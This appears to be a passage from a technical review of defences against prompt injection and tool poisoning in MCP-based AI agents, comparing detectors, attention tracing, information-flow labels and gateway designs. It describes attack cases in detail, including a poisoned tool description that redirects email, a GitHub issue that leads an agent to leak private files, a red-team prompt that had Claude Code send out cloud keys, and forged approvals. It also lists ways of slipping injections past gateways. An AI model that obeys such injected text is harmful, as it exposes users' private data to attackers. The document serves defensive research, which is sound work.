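The evidence from Ye and colleagues is narrower than Willison's (2026) reading of it as confirmation that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. They probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran many of the detailed experiments on gpt-oss-20b alone. According to their write-up, that model separates the roles unusually well. All the models they tested separated user text from assistant text, but fewer separated out reasoning.

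A linear probe can also miss information. If a model encodes the tool tag nonlinearly, the probe will measure low Toolness even though the tag still affects what the model does. Ye and colleagues attribute most models' resistance to plain hidden commands to memorisation, but a tag the probe missed could also explain it.

In their attack experiments, Ye and colleagues changed Userness only indirectly, by changing the text, and obedience changed too. They call role confusion a cause of successful attacks, which is plausible, but some other effect of the text could have contributed to both changes.

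There is also evidence that agents sometimes obey an injection after recognising it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect exposure, meaning that injected text is in the model's context. They distinguished this from commitment, meaning that the model goes on to act on the text. Their probes could still detect exposure in attacks they had selected because the agent obeyed them.

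Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had received an injection and the probe had flagged it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that in 47% of these turns the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Role confusion doesn't easily explain these cases, because a model that writes that a tool result looks risky has not simply mistaken it for the user's request. The model may have represented the command as both suspicious and authoritative, or it may have failed to connect the warning to its next action. This matters to defenders because a detector of exposure to an injection and a detector of commitment to following it can give opposite results for the same turn.

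### Testing a role probe as a detector

Ye and colleagues raise as an open question whether a mismatch between a text's tag and the role the probe measures could flag an injection before the model responds, but they report no detection rate.

Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI tested an adapted role probe on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless items for each. They placed the outside content in the user's message, below the task, so the probe measured how closely that content resembled system text, which ranks one level above user text in authority. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma.

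The probe did better on attacks that the model obeyed, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, than on attacks that failed, with 0.63 and 0.76. This fits the theory's prediction that successful attacks will look more like privileged text. But at an AUROC of about 0.8, a randomly chosen harmless item scores higher than a randomly chosen successful attack about one time in five. That is too often for a system that has to block content automatically. Gupta and Tembey call their version of the probe exploratory, and their results don't establish how well a Userness probe would work on MCP tool results.

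The Attention Tracker method measures how far a model's attention moves from the user's instruction to the outside content. In the same test, it reached 0.95 and 0.89 on the attacks whose instructions the models followed.

### How MindGuard traces a tool call

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to that computation. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to estimate which parts of the context influenced a tool call. The system is meant for tool poisoning, particularly poisoned tools that affect an agent without ever running.

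In an example from Invariant Labs, the poisoned description of an adding tool redirected the user's email to the attacker. The agent's call to the legitimate email tool looks normal on its own, and MindGuard is meant to trace the attacker's address to its source.

MindGuard first divides the context into the user's request, the description of each tool, and the results of earlier calls. It also splits the new call into the tool's name and its arguments, and analyses the two separately. Copying an address into an argument produces strong, concentrated attention, which could otherwise hide the fainter pattern linked to the choice of tool.

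Next, MindGuard combines the attention weights from all the model's layers into one table, giving the middle layers the most weight. Some tokens, called "attention sinks", attract a lot of attention from everywhere but carry little meaning. MindGuard finds them by their high total attention and its even spread, and removes them. Without this removal, average precision on Qwen3-8B dropped by 36%.

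MindGuard then calculates the influence of each part of the context on each part of the call by squaring the relevant weights and adding them up. Squaring keeps many tiny weights from adding up to a large influence. A hundred weights of 0.01 and two weights of 0.5 both add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.01 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the result a decision dependence graph. Its lines run from the parts of the context to the parts of the call, and each line is labeled with the strength of the influence.

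Finally, MindGuard calculates a ratio for every tool that the agent did not call:

ratio = influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

Suppose the adding tool has an influence of 0.6 on the address, the user's request 0.2 and the email tool's description 0.3. The ratio is then 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. If the adding tool were harmless and had an influence of 0.05, the ratio would be 0.1. MindGuard flags a call when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold and identifies the tool responsible. It does this after the model has written the call but before the call runs, and adds less than a second.

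### MindGuard's results

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on MCPTox, a tool-poisoning benchmark that draws on real MCP servers, using seven configurations of open models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families. MindGuard had to distinguish calls that a poisoned tool description had hijacked from harmless calls made when the model had ignored a poisoned description in its context. A scanner that read only the descriptions would have had little basis for telling the two groups apart, so the comparison does test whether a model's attention shows that it is acting on a poisoned description.

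Average precision, which summarises the precision of a detector's alarms across its possible detection rates, ranged from 81.6% for Mistral 7B to 98.1% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The higher range in the abstract, 94 to 99%, matches a second test in which the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned descriptions.

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, Wang and colleagues report how the error rates change with the threshold:

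| Threshold | Hijacked calls flagged | Normal calls flagged, poisoned context | Normal calls flagged, clean context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The MindGuard paper highlights the last row, a detection rate of 91.2% with 0.9% false positives. The model produced only 68 hijacked calls, so that rate means MindGuard caught 62 of them. With so few calls, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 82% to 96%.

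The strict threshold of 0.9 can also miss attacks with subtler wording, which the table doesn't show. Wang and colleagues describe two such attacks, both on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. One made the agent delete an email that the user wanted to mark as read, and the other changed the destination of a driving route. They present these as successes for MindGuard because the ratios, 0.51 and 0.38, are higher than those of clean calls, but a threshold of 0.9 would have missed both. A threshold of 0.3 would catch them, but in this configuration it also flagged 30% of normal calls in poisoned contexts and 8.2% in clean ones.

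An attacker might try to write a tool description that changes the call while drawing little of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, since a description has to influence the model to hijack it. They acknowledge that the argument is heuristic and that attention doesn't strictly measure causation. They also offer a proof that any call MindGuard passes meets their definition of security. That definition uses the same attention scores, so the proof can't rule out an attack that influences the model in a way the scores don't measure.

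MindGuard's ratio would also have missed the GitHub repository attack, which arrived in a tool result. The graph includes results of earlier calls, but the ratio covers only the descriptions of tools that the agent did not call. Extending the ratio to results would not be simple, because in normal work an agent's next call often depends on what the last one returned, so strong influence from a result is not unusual.

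### Who can read a model's internal states

Role probes need activations and MindGuard needs attention weights, both of which exist only on the computers that run the model. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can read them for its own closed models, and Wang and colleagues intended MindGuard mainly for such providers. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have already developed classifiers that use activations to monitor for harmful requests, which is a different task from detecting injections in tool results.

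An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the same signals. It can train a probe for that model, and it also has the user's request and the full context. If it also runs its own gateway, its model server could send the gateway a warning about a suspicious call.

A third-party gateway in front of a closed model cannot access the model's activations or attention weights. The agent in the GitHub demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, so only the model's provider could have probed it as it read the issue. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that a detector that reads the content of tool calls can work at a gateway, whereas MindGuard cannot, but is less able to detect attacks that leave the agent's visible behaviour unchanged.

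A provider could in principle return a warning with each response without revealing any activations. The host would still have to pass the warning to the MCP gateway, because the model's responses don't travel through the gateway.

As another way around the problem, Dong and colleagues suggest probing a small open model that reads the same text. They gave Qwen3-8B conversations that other models had produced, and its probe detected exposure about as well as probes trained on those models. A gateway operator could run a model of that size. But Qwen3-8B received the agent's conversation, and an MCP gateway receives only the parts that pass between client and server. The small model's activations could also show only that an injection had arrived. Detecting whether the agent's own model was about to obey it would still require activations that the gateway cannot read.

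## The case for restricting actions instead of recognising attacks

A gateway can block a harmful action even if it cannot detect whether an agent is about to follow an injected instruction. In the GitHub attack, the harm came when private material appeared on a public page. A rule against publishing private material there would work however the attacker worded the issue.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft argue for such rules using the example of an email assistant. A user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the assistant to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. A detector might catch this, but it offers no guarantee. Costa and colleagues would have the software record that the email came from an untrusted source. While that email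 is in the assistant's context, the software would stop the assistant from writing to outside addresses, without having to decide whether the email contains an attack.

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. Anthropic reports that it has put most of its engineering effort into the limits.

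### Narrow permissions and closed exits

The oldest form of restriction is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. A gateway can apply it with an allowlist of permitted tools and arguments, which may differ from task to task. An agent reviewing the issues in a public repository needs to read only that repository. With such a list, the gateway would have rejected the call for private files.

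The US National Security Agency (NSA) blames the GitHub case on missing limits of this kind. According to its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), users of GitHub's server give its tools blanket access to public and private repositories, instead of permissions for particular repositories or operations. The agency recommends sorting tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle and running servers for private data locally. It also recommends checking every argument against a schema and an expected range, and using the operating system to block each tool from files and networks it does not need.

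The NSA recommends filtering data that leaves the organisation with an outgoing proxy that permits only specified addresses and access methods, or with a data loss prevention product, which looks for sensitive material. It still recommends that operators scan each tool's output for injected instructions. However, it describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

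Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most requests were presumably legitimate, so the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users approved. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to its workspace but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it stopped.

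An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 gives stronger support for restricting actions. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud login keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so there was no suspicious tool result to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the key file out of reach.

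### Labels that follow the data

Unlike an allowlist, information-flow control makes permission for a call depend on what the agent has read. It attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. In FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. Nobody can trace exactly which words a language model drew on, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in its context.

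Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. Under one, the agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data has not influenced the call. Under the other, it may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. An operator could handle the repository case by requiring at least one of these conditions for any call that publishes something:

allow the call if the context is trusted, or if R ⊆ S

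R is the set of people who can read the destination, and S is the set of people who are allowed to read everything in the context. R ⊆ S means that everyone in R is also in S.

| Step in the GitHub attack | Context afterwards: integrity | Context afterwards: permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for a review | Trusted | Anyone | None needed |
| Agent fetches the public issues | Untrusted | Anyone | Allow |
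| Agent reads private files | Untrusted | Developer only | Allow |
| Agent posts a public comment | – | – | Block: untrusted context, and the public may not read the private files |

The rule would also block the comment if the agent had read the private files before the issues. It would allow a comment based only on the public issues, so an attacker could still make the agent post something foolish. It would also let the agent publish a private file at the developer's request if no untrusted text was present. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure from a trusted context is probably intentional.

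The rule would also block some legitimate requests. A developer might ask the agent to read an issue, check the private roadmap and reply publicly with the planned release date, which produces the same labels as the attack.

An ordinary gateway has some of the facts that the rule needs, but not all of them:

| Fact | Gateway in front of the GitHub server | Host |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and arguments of each call | Yes | Yes |
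| Which repositories are private | Yes, if the operator lists them | Yes, with the same list |
| Which tools return text by strangers | Yes, if the operator marks them | Yes, with the same marks |
| Which calls belong to one task | Only roughly, from their order and timing | Yes |
| Text that reached the model by another route | No | Yes |
| Whether the developer asked for the comment | No | Yes |

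A gateway could therefore enforce a crude version of this restriction by refusing public writes for the rest of a session once the server had returned both public issues and private files. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack. But the gateway would keep refusing public writes after the developer moved on to an unrelated task, and it would miss a leak of private text that the host had opened directly from the developer's disk.

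### Planning before reading

With labels, one untrusted email in the context taints everything the agent does afterwards, including the actions the user wanted. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids this by planning the agent's actions before it reads any outside data.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes CaMeL as using two language models. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. CaMeL also checks each tool call against policies on where its arguments came from. For the review of a public repository, the program might fetch the issues, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the developer the summary. Only the quarantined model would read the attacker's issue, and the program would contain no step that opened private files.

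FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes, but hides untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives a name such as "#read_emails_0" in place of the emails, which it can pass to another tool without reading them. When the next step depends on what the emails say, the planner can have a quarantined model read them and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer, but can hardly fit a new instruction into one bit. A quarantined model can also write a false or empty summary, which both designs would pass on to the user unless a stricter policy forbade it.

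A gateway can't run either design alone. CaMeL needs the user's request, and FIDES changes what the host shows the model. A gateway could in principle return a placeholder and substitute the real data when a later call passed through. But the host would have to teach its model to use placeholders, and the model would still be exposed to text arriving by other routes.

### What the restrictions cost

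Costa and colleagues measured how enforcing the rules affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where attackers plant instructions in tool results. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without rules. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

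| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues highlight that FIDES completes more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules, by 8 percentage points. But its completion rate was about 34 points lower than that of an agent without rules, partly because GPT-4o made mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

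Other losses came from the rules. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. Once the agent reads the file, its context is untrusted, so the rules block the payment. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

The perfect security result depends on two assumptions. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, but an operator has no such list of future attacks. They also treated tool descriptions as trusted, so the test did not cover tool poisoning. To cover tool poisoning as well, an operator would have to combine labels with something like the pinning that Trail of Bits uses.

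*AgentSys* (2026) separately measures CaMeL and other defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard is a trained detector, and the systems below it in the comparison restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% |
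| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. It has the model write a whole program in advance, which may be harder for a model as small as GPT-4o-mini than choosing one call at a time, so a stronger model might lose fewer tasks. The detector PIGuard also lowered task completion, by 20 points, and still let a few attacks through.

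AgentSys did best overall in its developers' own test. Before each tool call, its main agent specifies which fields it will accept, such as a name and an email address. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields. This limits what an attacker can pass to the main agent, but a text field can still contain the attacker's words, and AgentSys relies on a language model to check some of the workers' actions. Its 0.8% rate was measured against a standard attack and doesn't carry the guarantee that CaMeL's design aims for.

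*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), another successor to CaMeL, reports holes in CaMeL's defences and defines a small programming language for agents with built-in information-flow control. An agent written in the language ran AgentDojo's banking tasks, but some classes of tasks needed weaker defences. The language requires the programmer to state each exception explicitly.

### Who writes the rules

Critics reasonably object that someone has to label the data and write the policies, which is laborious. CaMeL's policies are specific to each group of tools, but Costa and colleagues reduced the work by using three generic policies across all four environments. They also point out that software can infer some labels, for example by treating the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers.

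Progent and DRIFT rely largely on a language model to decide which actions to allow. Progent's model writes a policy based on the user's task and updates it as the agent works, and a separate program enforces it. DRIFT's model plans a sequence of actions and checks whether the agent's next action fits. This saves labour, but the model can make mistakes when it writes or updates a policy, and the enforcing program will apply a bad policy as written.

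A related objection is that a general assistant needs broad permissions because its owner can't predict what it will have to do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) cites Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who judge that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to have reliable safety guarantees. One reply is to set permissions for each task instead of each agent. Another is to give the agent wide freedom inside a firm boundary, as Anthropic's sandbox does.

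Developers tend to widen that boundary to make their tools more useful. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, virtual machine updates broke them, and they sometimes needed to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which local servers to allow, and those servers run like any other software the user installs.

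### Harm through permitted tools

Allowing a tool can permit more than the operator intended. Claude Cowork's network allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because the product needs it to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

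Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because every function at a permitted address becomes a possible route for an attack. It fixed the problem with another proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. This proxy had to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. A gateway that checks only a tool's name has the same weakness as the original proxy.

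A policy can check the arguments of a tool call as well, but attacks that alter arguments are harder to catch than attacks that change which tool is called. Sinha remarks that a tool policy trivially catches an unsafe call once the call is visible, but his experiments concerned the choice of tool and excluded attacks that alter the arguments of a tool the task requires. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, explains that a fixed plan determines which calls run and in what order, but malicious data can still shape their arguments. A policy might restrict the recipient of an email, but a click is harder to restrict because its effect depends on what is on the screen.

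The attacker may not need an instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted false data that agents then acted on. They report making browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker chose, and running code through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A detector that looks for commands could miss such data. Choi and colleagues blame the agents' failure to separate trusted from untrusted data. Labels are meant to provide that separation.

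FIDES can label arguments individually, so it can require that a message's recipient come from a trusted source while letting the body include text from the web. This protects against misdirected messages but not against false statements in the body. Anthropic still inspects tool results before its models read them, because a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorised call.

### Approvals that may be forged

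Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data cannot solve the whole problem. They give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. Even without a hidden command, the email can mislead an agent if the approval is fake, but an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

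Their argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that considers a flow of information appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and under what authority it is shared. An attacker can falsify any of these, for example by forging an approval that would justify the action if it were real.

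The formal version compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is harmful. The agent must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p:

p + (1 − p) = 1

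If a system can't tell attacks from legitimate requests and acts on 20% of all requests, it carries out 20% of the attacks and blocks 80% of the legitimate actions. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so no policy can make both small.

The proof is sound but conditional, and it does not establish the "always" in the title. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that such a pair of situations need not exist in every deployment, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the agent can look up the refund in an approval system that the attacker can't alter, the two situations no longer look alike. But they argue that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each verification method covers only some claims. That is a reason to expect some errors from a fully autonomous agent, but it doesn't show that an attacker can always get past a narrow set of permissions.

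Their experiments support the argument unevenly. They gave two of Meta's injection classifiers 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The classifiers scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to chance. Neither was built to find such claims. A purpose-built classifier might do better, but it could not tell from the email alone whether a claim was true.

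In another test, an attacking model rewrote its emails over as many as 45 attempts per scenario. It got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Any sent email counted as a success, even a harmless one, and the assistant had instructions to act without asking. The attacking model often forged an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as real. The user had requested only reading tasks, so permissions limited to those tasks would have blocked every email the assistant sent. However, a gateway would need the user's request to set those permissions.

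A gateway needs less information to enforce some boundaries. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A gateway could enforce the approval rule itself, because the recipient's address is in the call's arguments.

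The repository case is harder because a comment requested by the developer and one requested by the attacker can produce identical MCP messages. The trade-off in the proof then applies in full. To avoid it, the gateway needs information from outside the traffic, such as the developer's confirmation of that particular comment. If the gateway asks for confirmation only when untrusted and private data are about to reach the public together, the developer should receive far fewer prompts than Claude Code's early users did, and may read them more carefully.

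## What a gateway can and cannot see

The developer's request is one of several inputs that shape a tool call. An MCP gateway receives only the inputs that pass between a client and a server. A model gateway sits between the host and the model provider's API, so it receives all the context the host has assembled.

| What shapes the call | MCP gateway | Model gateway |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not at all | Fully |
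| User's request | Not at all, except words the model copies into a call | Fully |
| Earlier turns | Partly: tool calls and results, without the conversation around them | Fully, if the host still sends them |
| Tool descriptions | Fully for servers behind the gateway, otherwise not at all | Fully |
| Tool results | Fully for servers behind the gateway, before the host edits them | Fully, after the host edits them |
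| The host's built-in tools | Not at all | Their descriptions and the results the host sends |
| Memory of past conversations | Not at all, unless an MCP server stores it | Whatever the host loads into the prompt |
| The model's reasoning | Not at all | Only what the provider returns |
| The model's activations | Not at all | Not at all |

"Fully" means only that the text passes through the gateway. A detector may still be unable to interpret it.

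### Paths around the gateway

The first gap is local servers, whose messages don't cross a network where a company could put a proxy. Under the transport rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the client launches a local server as a subprocess, a program it starts and controls, and the two exchange messages directly. To inspect these messages, someone has to change the host's settings so that the client launches a wrapper, which then runs the server. If a user adds another local server without the wrapper, the gateway has no record of it.

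Many agents also have built-in tools for running shell commands, opening web pages and reading files, which the host runs without MCP. In the repository case, a coding agent with a shell could fetch the issues with GitHub's command-line program instead of GitHub's MCP server. The attacker's text would then reach the model without passing through the gateway. If the agent used the same program to read the private files and open the pull request, the whole attack would bypass the gateway. Blocking an MCP tool doesn't necessarily prevent this, because an agent whose call fails may try the shell instead.

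The developer could also paste the issue into the chat. The attacker's text would then bypass the gateway and reach the model labeled as user input instead of tool output. The malicious prompt in Anthropic's internal exercise with Claude Code reached the model this way.

A tool result can also link to a file instead of including it. The file's contents pass through the gateway if the client requests the file from the same MCP server, but if the client fetches it directly from the web or the local disk, the gateway receives only the link.

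### Content that a detector can miss

MCP transmits images and audio as encoded data. A model that accepts images can read a sentence in a screenshot, but a text classifier receives only a long string of letters and digits unless the gateway first extracts the words.

A detector can also miss text in a field it doesn't check. A tool can return its result as ordinary content, structured data, or both. Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that tools returning structured data also return the same data as text. A malicious server could put a harmless summary in one field and an instruction in the other, and the host decides which the model receives. Protocol errors, such as a message about an unknown tool, need checking too, because clients may pass them to the model.

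An attacker can also split an instruction across several messages. They might open an issue requesting "full credits" in the project's documentation, and publish a contributors' guide on a website that defines full credits as a list of everything the author has worked on, including private projects. The agent could fetch the issue through one server and the guide through another. Each text looks fairly harmless alone, but the model processes them together. A gateway in front of both servers could check them together only if it stored the first text and could link both to the same conversation.

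The host can then change what the gateway has inspected. It may shorten a long result, add its own wording or replace older messages with a summary. Alexander (2026) warns in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that a summary can lose an identifier the model still needs. A summary could also drop an injected instruction, or restate it with no sign that it came from a third party. The gateway could therefore flag text the model never received, or approve text that the host later made more persuasive.

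### What a model gateway adds

A model gateway fills most of these gaps because it receives the context after the host has edited it. That context includes role labels, pasted text, and the output of built-in tools. In the repository case, the gateway would receive both the developer's request to review the open issues and the model's request to read private files. A second language model could judge whether the review required the private files.

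Sending model traffic through a gateway reduces users' privacy, because the gateway reads everything they write to the model. The operator also needs a host that allows this routing. Some providers store earlier turns on their own servers, so the host may send a reference to the conversation instead of the full text.

A model gateway receives the call that the model requests, but that call may never run, because the host may ask the user for approval and the user may refuse. The MCP gateway receives the call that the client sends. An operator who runs both gateways can compare their records, but has to match them by tool name, arguments and time unless the host attaches a shared identifier. Neither gateway receives the model's activations.

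### The July 2026 revision

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a revision that changes how a gateway can connect one call with another. Previously, a client opened an HTTP connection with an `initialize` exchange, and the server could issue a session ID, which the client repeated with every later request. The revision removed both the exchange and the session ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

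The purpose was to make remote servers easier to run. Sessions had tied each client to one copy of a server or required all copies to share session data. Now any copy can answer any request.

A server that needs to keep state between calls can give the model a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In Alexander's example, the tool `create_basket` returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it when it calls `add_item`. The protocol doesn't mark this string as a handle, so a gateway has to infer its purpose from the names and descriptions around it.

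The loss of sessions has little effect on a detector that examines each message separately. It does affect the crude rule that would have stopped the repository attack, which refuses public writes once the server has returned both public issues and private files. To apply that rule, a gateway has to group related calls, and the session ID was an obvious way to do so.

However, session IDs had never reliably identified a task. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and that Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop applications opened one session at launch and kept it until they closed. With ChatGPT, a gateway applying the rule would have lost track of the private files before the agent tried to publish them. With a desktop application, it could have blocked a harmless comment in one conversation because of private files from another.

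The alternatives have weaknesses of their own:

| Way to group calls | What it groups | Problem in the repository case |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated user | Everything a person does with the server | It can block comments in unrelated conversations |
| Trace identifier | Operations the host has linked | The host has to send it and keep it throughout the task |
| State handle | Calls that use the same object | Reading a private file and posting publicly need not share a handle |
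| Time | Calls made close together | It mixes parallel tasks, and a slow attack can escape |

Trace identifiers are the most promising option for an operator who controls the host. Software engineers use them to follow a request through several systems. The July revision standardises the names of the fields that carry them, so a trace can start in the host and continue through the client and server, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the host gave each task its own trace identifier, the gateway could keep a separate history for each task. If the host also sent the identifier to the model gateway, the operator could match the two gateways' records. But the specification doesn't require hosts to send trace identifiers.

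The AI company Hugging Face had the grouping problem before the revision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, Hugging Face first ran a server without sessions and could not track which clients were making which calls. It then started using session IDs for analytics. Server makers in general seem to have relied on session IDs less. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 open-source repositories, in which 90% did not use session IDs in their application code and 0.7% used them for routing in a proxy or gateway.

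#### Tool lists, handles and headers

Pinning should trigger fewer false alarms for honest servers, because their tool lists are no longer allowed to vary between connections or change because of an earlier call. Servers should also return tools in a consistent order, so that a fingerprint of the whole list changes only when the tools do. The list can still depend on a user's permissions, so the gateway may need several approved copies.

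Clients can also reuse tool lists for longer. Each list now comes with a freshness period, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A client can therefore include a poisoned description in a new conversation without fetching it through the gateway again. The gateway has to store the lists it forwarded earlier to determine what the model may have received.

Handles give the gateway more evidence, but they also give attackers another target. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, warns that an attacker who uses prompt injection to read or plant a handle may gain a valid credential. Alexander recommends that servers with user authentication check on every call whether the user may use the handle, much as Google Docs checks permission to open a document. A stolen handle would then be useless to someone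 without access.

The check would not stop an injected instruction that makes the agent save private material in a shared folder that both the user and the attacker have access to. A gateway could flag a handle that first appeared in untrusted text, but this would cause some false alarms because people legitimately share handles with colleagues and reuse them in other conversations.

The revision also requires clients using HTTP to copy the method and tool name into message headers. The protocol's stated reason is to make routing and metering easier. The headers also let a gateway reject a call to a forbidden tool without reading the request body. But tool descriptions and results remain in message bodies, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot detect an injection in either.

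### Inspecting remote servers before use

An operator may want to inspect a remote server's tools before connecting agents to it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tested how often an outside scanner could do this. The sample contained all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that hosts MCP servers. Only 76 of the 179 accepted a connection.

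Of those 76 servers, 63 required credentials before they would list their tools, six failed to complete the connection, and seven listed their tools openly. A scanner rated all seven safe, but at least one offered no tools. Seven servers are also far too few to estimate how common tool poisoning is.

Of the reachable servers, 82.9% required credentials, and Sohail describes these as opaque to automated security analysis. That applies to a scanner without an account, but a gateway carrying an authorised client's traffic receives the tool list like any other message. An operator can therefore connect the gateway first and withhold the tools until someone has reviewed them, as mcp-context-protector does.

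Sohail also proposes a public log of signed tool definitions. A gateway could compare a server's definitions with the logged version, and researchers could inspect the log without an account. The log would require a change to MCP and the cooperation of server operators.

The same study found that most of the reachable servers were on one network. Cloudflare's network accounted for 65 of the 76, three other networks had three each, and two had one each. Sohail measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds the squares of the shares and equals 1 when a single network has everything:

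HHI = (65² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 76² ≈ 0.736

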